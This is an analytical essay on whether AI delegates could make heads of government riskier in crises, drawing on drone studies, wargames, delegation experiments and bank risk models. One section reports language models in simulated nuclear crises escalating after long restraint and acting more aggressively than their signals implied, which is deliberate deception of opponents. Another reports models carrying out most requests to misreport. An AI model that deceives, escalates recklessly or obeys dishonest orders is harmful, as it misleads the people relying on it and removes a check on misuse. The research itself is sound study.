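Researchers know more about drones than about AI delegates. A drone spares a leader the risk of losing a pilot, so she may use force in cases where she would not have sent a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, cites studies in which American presidents, security officials and the public were all more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. He thinks this willingness has more to do with casualties than money, although a Predator drone costs just over $4 million and a crewed aircraft with similar abilities costs $17 million. CNAS (2018) says that drones gave policymakers options where they previously had none, or none so simple. In those cases, leaders would probably not have used force without drones.

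Macdonald and Schneider (2017), in *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, compared how George W. Bush and Barack Obama approached risk during the war in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2013, inferring each president's attitudes from the verbs in his statements. Bush's view of risk changed with the situation, while Obama's stayed constant. In a later article, *How Will Trump Wage War?*, they explain that Obama was more risk-averse and relied heavily on drones, while Bush was readier to use crewed aircraft. Drone strikes in Somalia, Yemen and Pakistan rose from around 50 under Bush to more than 500 under Obama.

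If cautious leaders make the most use of a protective technology, it may increase confrontations most among leaders who would otherwise have held back. But the strike counts do not show that Obama used more force because he had drones. Macdonald and Schneider attribute some of the rise to a larger supply of better drones, and some strikes may have replaced raids or crewed bombing, which a researcher would also have to count to measure the effect on total force. Two presidents are also too few to separate the effect of personality from everything else that changed between 2001 and 2013.

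Political weakness may also matter. Chavez and Gannon (2023) examined American military operations from 1989 to 2021 and found that presidents with higher disapproval ratings tended to use higher-technology forces. They argue that a vulnerable president wants to avoid risk and to keep more control over an operation and how it looks to the public. An AI delegate that promised tight control of a crisis might therefore appeal most to a leader who could not politically survive a failure. However, Chavez and Gannon studied the means presidents chose, and choosing missiles over soldiers does not necessarily mean using force more often.

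A leader may know exactly what drones can do and still use them more because nobody on her side will die. The drone evidence is therefore relevant to the third link of the argument, that leaders who see less danger take more risk, but it provides little evidence about whether they would overrate an AI delegate.

### What happens when someone shoots the drone down

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg argues that drones can limit escalation in this way even if they make leaders more willing to use force in the first place. Losing a drone causes less anger than losing a crew, and a government feels less need to destroy the weapons that shot it down.

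He tested this with 28 people with military experience, divided at random into seven teams. Each team played a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend how to respond after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance plane. Four teams read that the plane was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12 and that its four crew members were dead. The rest of the scenario was identical.

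All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended a strike anyway, there was a 1 in 35 chance that all three would be in the crewed group. The difference is therefore unlikely to be luck, but seven games are too few to estimate how large it would be among other officers.

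The drone teams proposed measures such as a diplomatic protest, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force near the border. They still worried about looking weak, but one officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The teams that had lost a crew were angrier and took more risks. Two of them sent forces into the other country to recover the bodies. Even so, they tried to keep their strikes small. One planned to hit a single missile site from friendly airspace, and another chose military hangars to reduce the risk of casualties.

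Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers about a similar scenario. They chose from five responses that ranged from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses when the rival had shot down a drone than when it had shot down a crewed aircraft, even if the pilot had been rescued. Crew deaths therefore cannot explain the whole difference.

Both tests began after the aircraft was in the air, so they could not show whether a government with drones would fly more missions. The teams also faced no live opponent who could exploit their restraint. Lin-Greenberg reports another wargame in which leaders were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected little retaliation. He also told an audience at Boston University that drones create a moral hazard, and the university's *The Remote Revolution* summarises his view that this makes conflict more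 frequent but generally less intense.

Replacing crewed aircraft with drones can raise the risk of war even if restraint makes each shootdown far less likely to lead to one, because there may be many more shootdowns. Suppose a government flies ten crewed missions a year near a rival's border. The rival shoots down 2 per cent of them, and 30 per cent of shootdowns lead to war, so the expected number of wars is 0.06 a year. With drones, the government flies thirty missions a year and the rival shoots down 6 per cent, so there are nine times as many shootdowns. If 3 per cent of these lead to war, the expected number of wars falls slightly, to 0.054 a year. If 4 per cent do, it rises to 0.072.

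The comparison with drones may make AI delegates look safer than they are. Losing a drone causes less escalation because nobody is aboard. The prime minister's frigates would still have crews if an AI delegate managed the crisis, and if the neighbour sank one, she and her voters would be as angry as if her human staff had been in charge. A delegate could therefore tempt her into more confrontations, as drones might, without making her response to a loss any milder.

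### Human players and AI systems

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which human players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve to the other side. This is some evidence against the idea that they turned to machines because machines felt safe. A player who gives her systems more autonomy as a threat presumably expects this to look dangerous, as with the automated nuclear threats discussed earlier.

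RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. This would be a serious weakness in a delegate meant mainly to contain a crisis. If the neighbour turned two of his ships around to offer a way out, a delegate that mistook the move for regrouping might advise the prime minister to press on. However, the finding is a judgement about future systems based on an exploratory game, and the language models that governments might use today did not exist in 2020.

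CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a randomised trial, run as crisis games in early 2023, that varied what players knew about a rival great power's use of AI. This information had no observable effect on their strategy. Players generally combined diplomatic, economic and other instruments, whatever the rival's level of AI. The result is mildly reassuring about how leaders would react to an adversary's AI delegate. But the trial did not vary the players' own advisers, so it did not test whether an AI adviser would make them bolder.

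In *Algorithms and Influence* (2022), Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg observed that there was relatively little research on whether and how AI affects military decisions. Jacquelyn Schneider, who co-wrote the study of Bush and Obama, has since run games on AI and crisis escalation for several years at the Hoover Institution. Keating describes taking part in a simulated conflict in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). He thinks real commanders could soon face the choices his team made, because the United States is developing fleets of cheap AI-enabled drones to counter an invasion of Taiwan.

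Games like these could come much closer to the prime minister's decision if the organisers gave some teams an AI adviser and others human staff, and started the game before anyone had sent a ship. They would also need to ask each team, before it decided, how likely it thought war was. Otherwise they could not tell whether a team sent more ships because it felt safer, because its adviser was more aggressive, or because using the machine made it feel less responsible.

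### Simulated nuclear crises between AI models

Whether leaders trust AI delegates too much depends on how well the delegates manage crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) behaved when each played the leader of a nuclear power. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

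The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, in which the simulation replaced the chosen action with one up to three steps more severe. The opponent saw the result but was not told that it was an accident.

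At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76 per cent. A model's action reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents escalated its severe actions to the maximum. The models never used any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a small one to surrender. When a model took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

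The game's rules encouraged these alarming rates. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a bigger gap between the two actions meant a bigger gain. A side that gained enough territory won outright. A model that expected its opponent to use conventional forces could therefore often gain by using a nuclear weapon, and a model that made a concession was likely to lose territory. Some instructions also encouraged boldness. One leader's profile described him as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and one scenario included a warning that the player's opportunity might not come again. The models also faced no loss outside the game, whereas a real leader would have to live in the country after the war.

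The models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules cannot explain all of the results. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other in a crisis with no deadline, neither went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn four of a different scenario.

GPT-5.2's behaviour is especially relevant to a leader who judges a delegate by its record. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the nineteenth. It described the campaign as "controlled" and "strictly limited", but an accident turned it into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had noted GPT-5.2's restraint and predicted a conventional attack.

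The prime minister's delegate has handled a dozen small incidents without a shot being fired, and she might take this as proof that it is cautious. GPT-5.2's results suggest that a system with a long record of caution can still act very differently when time is running out. Payne warns that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the other details in those scenarios. The lesson for a leader is much the same either way, since a real crisis will also differ from earlier incidents in several ways at once.

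The models' own comments were also a poor guide to their reliability. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation and that its analytical approach might make it overconfident. On the same turn, it escalated sharply by threatening a strategic nuclear attack. A leader who read such an admission might reasonably think her delegate was being careful, but she would learn more about its reliability by comparing its past forecasts with what happened.

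A delegate that negotiates would also need the other side to believe what it says. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but at middling levels of escalation it went further than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that he was surprised by how easily the models grasped the potential of deception. Deceiving an opponent may help a leader win a concession, but the opponent is then less likely to believe her when she says her ships are turning back.

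### Earlier simulations

In an earlier wargame, run by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, all five language models escalated. According to Stanford HAI's summary, the worst was the only one not trained with human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The human comparison makes this study valuable, since Payne's had none, but its models are now several generations old. Payne also expected newer versions to replace his three models soon, and perhaps to behave differently.

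War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) argues that both AI players and their games need calibrating. It calls for games designed like scientific experiments, with controlled conditions and enough repetitions to test a hypothesis. Until researchers run the same models through games with different rules, it will be hard to tell how much of the escalation in Payne's games came from the models and how much from the scoring.

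### Playing a leader and serving one

Payne's models played heads of state, with no one above them to give orders, set limits or overrule them. A faithful AI delegate would try to carry out the wishes of the real leader it served. It might choose the concessions that Payne's models never chose if she wanted above all to avoid war, or behave much as GPT-5.2 did under a deadline if she told it to win back lost territory by a set date. A model that plays a reckless leader may only be following its instructions, so its choices are weak evidence about what it would advise a cautious one.

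Payne says no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, though he expects AI to play a growing part in assessing escalation and communicating during crises. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes a related objection to studies like his, arguing that governments are unlikely ever to hand control of nuclear launches to machines and that the real danger is AI making people more likely to go to war, through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines. Simulations in which models play only each other cannot measure that danger, because they include no people whose confidence AI could raise.

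Experiments and wargames can still reveal faults that a leader should know about before she trusts a delegate, such as caution that disappears under a deadline. Current evidence gives her little reason to assume that a language model will keep a crisis from escalating. Finding out whether it would do worse than her human staff would require a wargame with both.

Simulations could also cause overconfidence. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests that leaders could use AI to explore many possible crises and see where escalation tends to run out of control. It also warns that overconfidence in simple models of war contributes more to the worst strategic disasters than pure irrationality does. If the prime minister's delegate had contained 990 of 1,000 simulated crises, she might put the chance of failure in a real crisis at 1 per cent. But the simulated neighbour would do only what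 the simulation's designers, or another model, predicted he might do. The runs would measure how often the delegate succeeds against that neighbour, and adding more runs would not make him more like the real one.

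## Experiments on responsibility when people act through others

A leader might take more risks through a delegate even if she knows exactly how good it is. If the delegate shares responsibility for a decision, she may expect less guilt or blame when things go badly. If she acts through layers of people and software, the harm may also feel distant. In the earlier model, both effects lower D, the weight she gives to a disaster.

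Responsibility here can mean felt responsibility, which is the guilt a leader expects to feel; public blame, which is what voters and colleagues will do to her; or legal liability, which is what a court could do to her. These can differ, since a leader can feel guilty about a war that everyone else blames on her generals.

### Acting through people

Heads of government already act through staff, so AI matters only if it changes responsibility more than staff do. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing. Principals tended to hire the agents who gave least. Hamman and colleagues suggest that principals feel less responsible when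 they delegate, while agents feel that they are only carrying out orders. A prime minister who wants a hard line could similarly appoint hard-line advisers, or buy hard-line software, without giving an aggressive order herself.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured how people punish someone who delegates a decision. They put students in Zurich into groups of four. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give himself and the second player 9 each and the other two 1 each. He could also hand the choice to the second player, who stood to gain just as much from the unfair split. One of the two players who stood to lose from that split could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the others.

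First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and the second player chose it, they lost 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. When punishment was possible, 56 per cent of first players delegated, compared with 17 per cent when it was not. In a ten-round version, delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five, and the players who lost out from the unfair split did not learn to punish delegation more.

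In another version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die with a 40 per cent chance of choosing the unfair split. He lost 2.98 points to punishment if the die chose the unfair split and 4.64 if he chose it himself. Delegating to the die therefore reduced the punishment by about 36 per cent, compared with about 69 per cent for delegating to a person.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people assign blame according to how much each player raised the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose voters think the chance of war was 1 per cent before the prime minister acted, and that she raised it to 4 per cent by handing the crisis to a delegate. If the delegate's decision then starts a war, she caused 3 of the 99 points by which the probability rose and the delegate caused the other 96, so a human delegate would take about 97 per cent of the blame. But the measure assigns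 no responsibility to chance, so if voters see an AI delegate as a chance device like a die, she takes all the blame. The students treated people who used a real die more leniently than the measure implies. Still, the prime minister's share of the blame depends largely on whether the public sees an AI delegate as a colleague or a device.

### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on delegating to machines, which concern dishonesty. In the first study, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls on a screen. They earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the rest had to delegate the reports to a simple program through one of three interfaces.

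| Who reported, and how participants instructed the program | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Participants reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Program, after participants specified what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Program, after participants chose one of three sets of example data | about 50% |
| Program, after participants set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

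A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were nearly the same. Köbis and colleagues think vague interfaces make cheating easier because people can get the result they want without explicitly asking for it.

The dial probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so participants choosing at random would have been classed as honest 14 per cent of the time, about as often as the actual participants were. Moving the dial one notch from "maximize accuracy" counted as partial cheating. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the size of the reported rolls instead of these categories. People using the example data or the dial were also more likely to ask for full cheating, which is hard to explain as a casual choice of setting.

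Those two studies had no human delegates. In a third, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more. In a fourth study, participants earned money and then reported it for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they asked human agents to declare 85.0 per cent of their income and machines to declare 82.9 per cent. So when principals could give the same instructions to people and machines, they made similar requests of both.

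Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, even though they earned more by obeying. The language models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die task. These models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions made most of them honest. But an AI delegate that carries out an order a human aide would have refused removes a check on the leader, whatever she feels about the order.

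Köbis and colleagues also let principals choose an agent by looking at its past reports. Principals preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A leader could likewise choose between AI systems by looking at their records in past crises.

### Distance and the moral buffer

The engineer and former US Navy pilot Missy Cummings wrote about the moral buffer in a 2004 article on weapon controls. An operator who directs a missile by clicking on icons sees no people, and the screen can make the attack feel like office work. If the software also recommends the target, the operator may come to feel that the software made the choice. Her argument is about design and does not establish how much a given interface changes what people do.

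The dial in Köbis and colleagues' experiment puts some distance between people and their lies. A prime minister who has to write "send three frigates across the neighbour's bows" knows what she is ordering. If she can instead set her delegate's goal to "protect our claim" and its priority to "high", she may get the same manoeuvre without picturing it. A government could guard against this by requiring leaders to approve specific actions, but the experiment's rule-based interface suggests that some of the effect would remain. Honesty there was still about 20 points lower than among people who reported for themselves.

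However, a head of government is already far from the violence. She gives vague instructions to ministers and hears about the results from people who were not there. Putting an AI between her and the violence may change less for her than for an officer who used to look through a periscope. She might lose more if the AI replaces the admiral who knows the crews and can tell her what a collision would do to them.

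In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino and colleagues (2025) had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack when bystanders might be hurt. Cadets reported less responsibility when an AI system supported them, whether the system was aggressive or cautious. Yet an indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling that one's own action caused an outcome, rose in the morally difficult trials. The study compared AI support with no AI support, so a human adviser might have reduced reported responsibility just as much.

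### Sharing a decision

*Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) compared human and computer partners in an experiment with 399 participants in Jena. In one version, two people each chose between a fair split and a selfish one, and the selfish split took effect only if both chose it. It gave them 6 units each instead of 5 and cut a third person's share from 5 to 1. In another version, a computer replaced one of the two deciders and chose selfishly as often as people had in earlier sessions. Other participants decided alone.

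People who decided alone rated their responsibility for the outcome 14 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people with a human partner. People with a computer partner rated it 2 points lower than those with a human partner, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 9 points lower to 4 higher, so the experiment makes a large effect unlikely. Guilt and selfish choices did not differ significantly either, but the interval for guilt was wider, from 10 points lower to 12 higher. An earlier conference version by Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) had reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility. One such effect remains in the 2018 paper, where people felt more responsible for the earnings of a partner whom the computer had displaced, which makes sense because that partner no longer had a say.

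An AI delegate might work alongside a leader's staff instead of replacing them. Kirchkamp and Strobel cite an experiment in which people felt less responsible for a group's result as the group grew from two members to eight. If responsibility divided equally, adding an AI system would reduce the share of a ruler with one adviser from a half to a third, and that of a prime minister in a cabinet of twenty from a twentieth to a twenty-first. Leaders who rule almost alone would therefore feel the largest drop in responsibility.

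Some people do seem to use AI for this purpose. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman asked people to divide $10 with a stranger and let them involve ChatGPT. It carried out the transfer but made the task take much longer. About 35 per cent involved it anyway, and they gave significantly less. They may have already meant to give less, so the AI did not necessarily make them meaner. But people who generally care more about others were more likely to involve it, as one would expect if they were trying to ease their consciences.

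Other experiments found no harm, or even a benefit. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people behaved about as generously towards a language model whether their partner had chosen to delegate to it or it had taken over at random. Hidden delegation did not lower payoffs. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports the opposite effect from the die-rolling experiments. In a collective-risk dilemma, members of a group must together pay enough into a common fund or risk losing what they have kept. This game resembles a nuclear crisis more closely than lying about dice does, because a selfish player can lose everything too. Delegates may help in such games by making people settle on a plan before anyone provokes them.

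### Blame for trusting a machine

Besides her own guilt, a leader has to consider what voters will do if the delegate fails. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) asked people to solve ten logic puzzles and then choose whether their own score or an agent's would decide a third person's pay. The agent was either another participant or an algorithm that performed as well as the participants in the room. The third person could then reward or punish the choice. The type of agent made no difference after good results, but after bad ones, people who had delegated to the algorithm were punished less than those who had delegated to another participant.

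Participants did not seem to anticipate this, since they delegated to machines and humans at similar rates. Leaders can't be tempted by a way of escaping blame that they don't know about. However, politicians have more practice than students at predicting who will be blamed.

There is also competing evidence. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which impartial observers rewarded people more for delegating to a human than to a computer, regardless of the outcome. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) found that observers saw selfish people as more responsible if they had followed an AI's advice than if they had followed a person's, but found no difference in how much the observers punished them.

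These results are compatible. Feier and colleagues' delegators had made a choice that looked reasonable but turned out badly, and everyone could see that the algorithm was as good as a person. Leib and colleagues' decision-makers had been selfish, which is harder to excuse. A prime minister might be treated leniently if her well-tested AI delegate misread a radar track. But if the system were new and her admirals had warned her about it, voters would have an obvious reason to blame her for trusting it, and could easily blame her more than if a human had made the same mistake.

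Somebody further down might take the blame instead. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, a nearby human who may have had little control over a machine absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers. In a naval crisis, this could be the lieutenant monitoring the delegate.

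Leaders knew how to use subordinates this way long before AI. Bartling and Fischbacher quote the political scientist Pendleton Herring, who wrote in 1940 that a president should give his generals responsibility for particular objectives, so that if they fail "they can be disgraced and removed". Nobody can disgrace software, so a leader has a reason to keep an officer working alongside it who can take the blame. But the public may blame that officer less than the leader hopes. Feier and colleagues cite experiments in which people faulted humans who monitored an AI less than humans who worked without one.

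Legal liability and public blame can fall on different people. After a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, some Arizonans attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been watching her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but she was the person closest to the crash and the only one charged.

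The law probably does little to restrain a head of government, with or without AI. Serving leaders are generally immune from prosecution in other countries' courts, and courts at home seldom try a leader for deciding to use force. Officers face more legal risk, because a commander can be guilty of war crimes that he should have known his subordinates were about to commit. It is unclear how far that rule extends to software, which is not a subordinate in the ordinary sense. An AI delegate may therefore change an officer's legal position much more than a prime minister's.

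### What AI would add for a head of government

These experiments used small stakes and mostly anonymous strangers, and no participant faced an adversary or an election. Their most useful lesson for the prime minister is that acting through people already relieves her of a lot of responsibility. An AI delegate could relieve her of even more, or leave her with more responsibility than human delegates do.

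In the earlier model with logarithmic gains, a leader with human staff loses 50 units in a disaster and accepts a 2 per cent risk of one. Suppose 20 of those units are the blame that still reaches her. If voters are lenient about machine failures and using an AI delegate halves that blame, her loss falls to 40 units and she accepts a risk of 2.5 per cent. If voters instead treat the delegate as Bartling and Fischbacher's students treated the die, she keeps about 64 per cent of the full blame rather than 31 per cent. Her blame then roughly doubles to 42 units, her total loss rises to 72, and she accepts a risk of about 1.4 per cent.

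Blame makes up a smaller share of a leader's losses when the disaster is larger. Suppose a nuclear war would destroy a leader's country, and her total loss would be 2,000 units, including 20 from blame. Halving the blame would reduce that loss by only 0.5 per cent. Shifting responsibility should therefore tempt leaders mostly into limited clashes, where losing office is among the worst things that can happen to them. One of those clashes could still grow into a catastrophic war that nobody had chosen.

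## Banking data on trusted risk models and leverage

Banks use statistical models to decide how much risk they can take, and they record both what a model predicted and what happened afterwards. Governments have no comparable records for crises. Researchers can therefore use banking data to test, with real money at stake, whether people take more risk when a model shows less danger. The data also suggest that a low estimate of risk could lead to bolder conduct even if nobody believes it, a possibility the four-link argument leaves out.

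### From measured risk to leverage

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss a bank should exceed only with a small stated probability. If a bank has a one-day VaR of $50 million at the 99 per cent level, it should lose more than $50 million on about one day in a hundred. Leverage is total assets divided by equity, the owners' money, which absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $5 billion of equity has a leverage of 20, and a 5 per cent fall in the value of its assets would wipe out its equity.

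Suppose this bank keeps its equity, E, equal to its VaR. If A is its assets and v is its VaR per dollar of assets, then E = vA, so

A/E = 1/v

When v is 5 per cent, the bank can have a leverage of 20. If v falls to 2.5 per cent, it can have a leverage of 40, and the same $5 billion of equity supports $200 billion of assets. As with the leader who had logarithmic gains, the added risk-taking cancels the whole gain in safety. The bank's chance of failure stays the same because each dollar of assets is half as risky but the bank holds twice as many.

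A mistake about v does more damage here than in the leader's model. Suppose the bank means to run a 1 per cent chance of losing all its equity. It thinks v has fallen to 2.5 per cent, but v is still 5 per cent. At a leverage of 40, a loss of 2.5 per cent of its assets wipes out its equity. If gains and losses follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the chance of such a loss is about 12 per cent. The same mistake only doubled the leader's risk, but it multiplies the bank's by about twelve because losses of at least 2.5 per cent are much more common than losses of at least 5 per cent.

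### Leverage on Wall Street

Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, compared this formula with what large American banks did. If banks followed it exactly, leverage would rise by 1 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in v. At five Wall Street investment banks, it rose by only 0.38 to 0.48 per cent. On those figures, halving the measured risk would raise leverage by 30 to 39 per cent instead of doubling it, so the banks would keep more than half of the gain in safety.

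The formula worked much better in the financial crisis. From the third quarter of 2007 to the end of 2009, leverage moved almost one for one with v. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, average leverage at eight large banks fell by more than five pre-crisis standard deviations, while the ratio of VaR to equity barely changed. This is good evidence that banks cut back when they measure more danger, but weaker evidence that they expand when they measure less, because measured risk had stayed within a narrow band from 2001 to early 2007. Similarly, a leader who takes less risk when her delegate's estimate of danger rises may not take more when it falls.

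Some of the link may be arithmetic. If a bank borrows to buy safe government bonds, its leverage rises and its VaR per dollar of assets falls, even if nobody at the bank has looked at the VaR. Adrian and Shin also show that the pattern can arise even if a bank doesn't trust its own VaR. In their theoretical model, lenders limit how much a bank can borrow so that its chance of failure stays constant.

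Banks calculate VaR from past data, so it can lag behind events. In the crisis, the banks' VaR per dollar of assets peaked in June 2009, about six months after the risk implied by the prices of options on their shares. An AI delegate whose estimates came from a dozen quiet incidents at sea would have the same weakness. Adrian and Shin worry that the VaR rule makes banks lend freely in good times and withdraw credit when the financial system is under most stress. However, *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle* describes conditions in which the rule dampens these swings instead.

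### German banks that estimated their own risk

In 2007, new international rules called Basel II let banks use their own models to help determine how much equity they needed. A bank estimated the probability that each corporate borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate reduced the equity it had to hold. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines 1,603 German banks, 45 of which chose to use their own models. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years these banks had some loans whose estimates affected their capital requirements and others whose estimates did not.

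| Loans at the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate affected the capital requirement | 1.76% | 2.59% |
| Estimate did not affect it | 2.62% | 2.17% |

The banks underestimated defaults on loans where a low estimate reduced the equity they had to hold, and overestimated defaults on other loans. The two groups of loans had different borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same firm in the same year. The estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they affected how much capital a bank needed. Worse models are unlikely to explain this gap, because the approved models were better at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not.

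Incentives explain the pattern better. A small cut in the estimated default risk saved the most equity on loans that looked very safe, and those loans had the largest errors. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the banks predicted that 0.06 per cent would default, and 0.53 per cent did. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same firm in the same year. Yet the banks charged an average of 8.8 per cent interest on loans in the approved portfolios and 7.9 per cent on the others, which suggests they knew which loans were riskier. But Behn and colleagues could work out interest rates for only a small fraction of the loans.

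They calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the banks' required equity by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent. The 45 banks increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the other banks. The 45 were much larger, which might account for some of the difference. But within these banks, lending in approved portfolios also grew about 8 per cent more than lending in their other portfolios, so the lower capital requirement seems to have led to more lending. The study does not measure whether it led to more bank failures, and the extra loans may have benefited the firms that received them.

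Some of the errors could have been honest. If several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the lowest estimate of the risk may offer the best terms and win the loan. Its estimate will then tend to be too low even if every bank did its best, which economists call the winner's curse. This would explain why the banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio switched to the new rules, and why the errors were larger for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but they think the interest rates show that the banks knew about the risk.

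A leader who shops around for an AI delegate could suffer from the same curse. Suppose the true chance that the frigate mission leads to war is 4 per cent. Five AI systems estimate it independently, and each is equally likely to answer 2, 4 or 6 per cent. Their estimates are right on average, but the lowest of the five will average about 2.3 per cent. There is an 87 per cent chance that at least one system will answer 2 per cent, which is low enough for the prime minister to send the ships. She can end up overconfident even if none of the systems is biased, because she prefers the one that makes her plan look safest.

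### A hedge fund and the "London Whale"

Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund (a private investment fund for wealthy people and institutions), had about $4.8 billion in equity at the start of 1998, according to *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management*. The fund came close to failing after the Russian economy collapsed that August, and in September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York coordinated a rescue. According to the Congressional Research Service, the fund had enlarged its investments through extensive borrowing and derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. With a leverage of 25, meaning assets worth 25 times its equity, a fund of this size would hold $120 billion of assets, and a 4 per cent loss on them would use up all its equity.

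The fund's partners, who included two Nobel laureates in economics, had invested much of their own money in it. That makes misjudgment of the danger a more plausible explanation than moral hazard, though it does not prove that their models caused the misjudgment. Alquist and Lewis (2025) reviewed several episodes of hedge-fund distress in *Hedge Funds and Financial Stability* and concluded that this one was an isolated case. Alquist works for the industry's trade association, which has an interest in that conclusion, but one fund is still a poor basis for a general rule about people who trust models.

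The link between a model and permission to take risk is much clearer at JPMorgan Chase. In January 2012, the bank introduced a new VaR model in its chief investment office, where a trader nicknamed the "London Whale" had built up huge positions in credit derivatives. Treasury & Risk's *Dimon Grilled on Risk Model* (2012) quotes the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, telling senators that the change "did effectively increase the amount of risk this unit was able to take". He said the bank returned to the old model after finding that the new one might have contributed to the unit's losses. Those losses eventually reached $6.2 billion.

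JPMorgan and Senate investigators disagreed about what had gone wrong with the model. GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reports that the bank's task force blamed operational errors. *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit* reports that the investigators thought the bank had manipulated its models to give traders more freedom and reduce the capital it needed. Either way, the model's lower risk estimates allowed the traders to take more risk. But the Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that the investigators also found the unit had ignored limits on risk-taking, so it might have taken many of the same risks under the old model.

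### Did people believe the Gaussian copula?

Before 2008, banks bundled bonds and mortgage securities into pools and sold slices of each pool to investors. The lowest slice took the first losses, and the top slice lost money only if many of these assets defaulted together. The top slice's safety therefore depended on how closely defaults were correlated.

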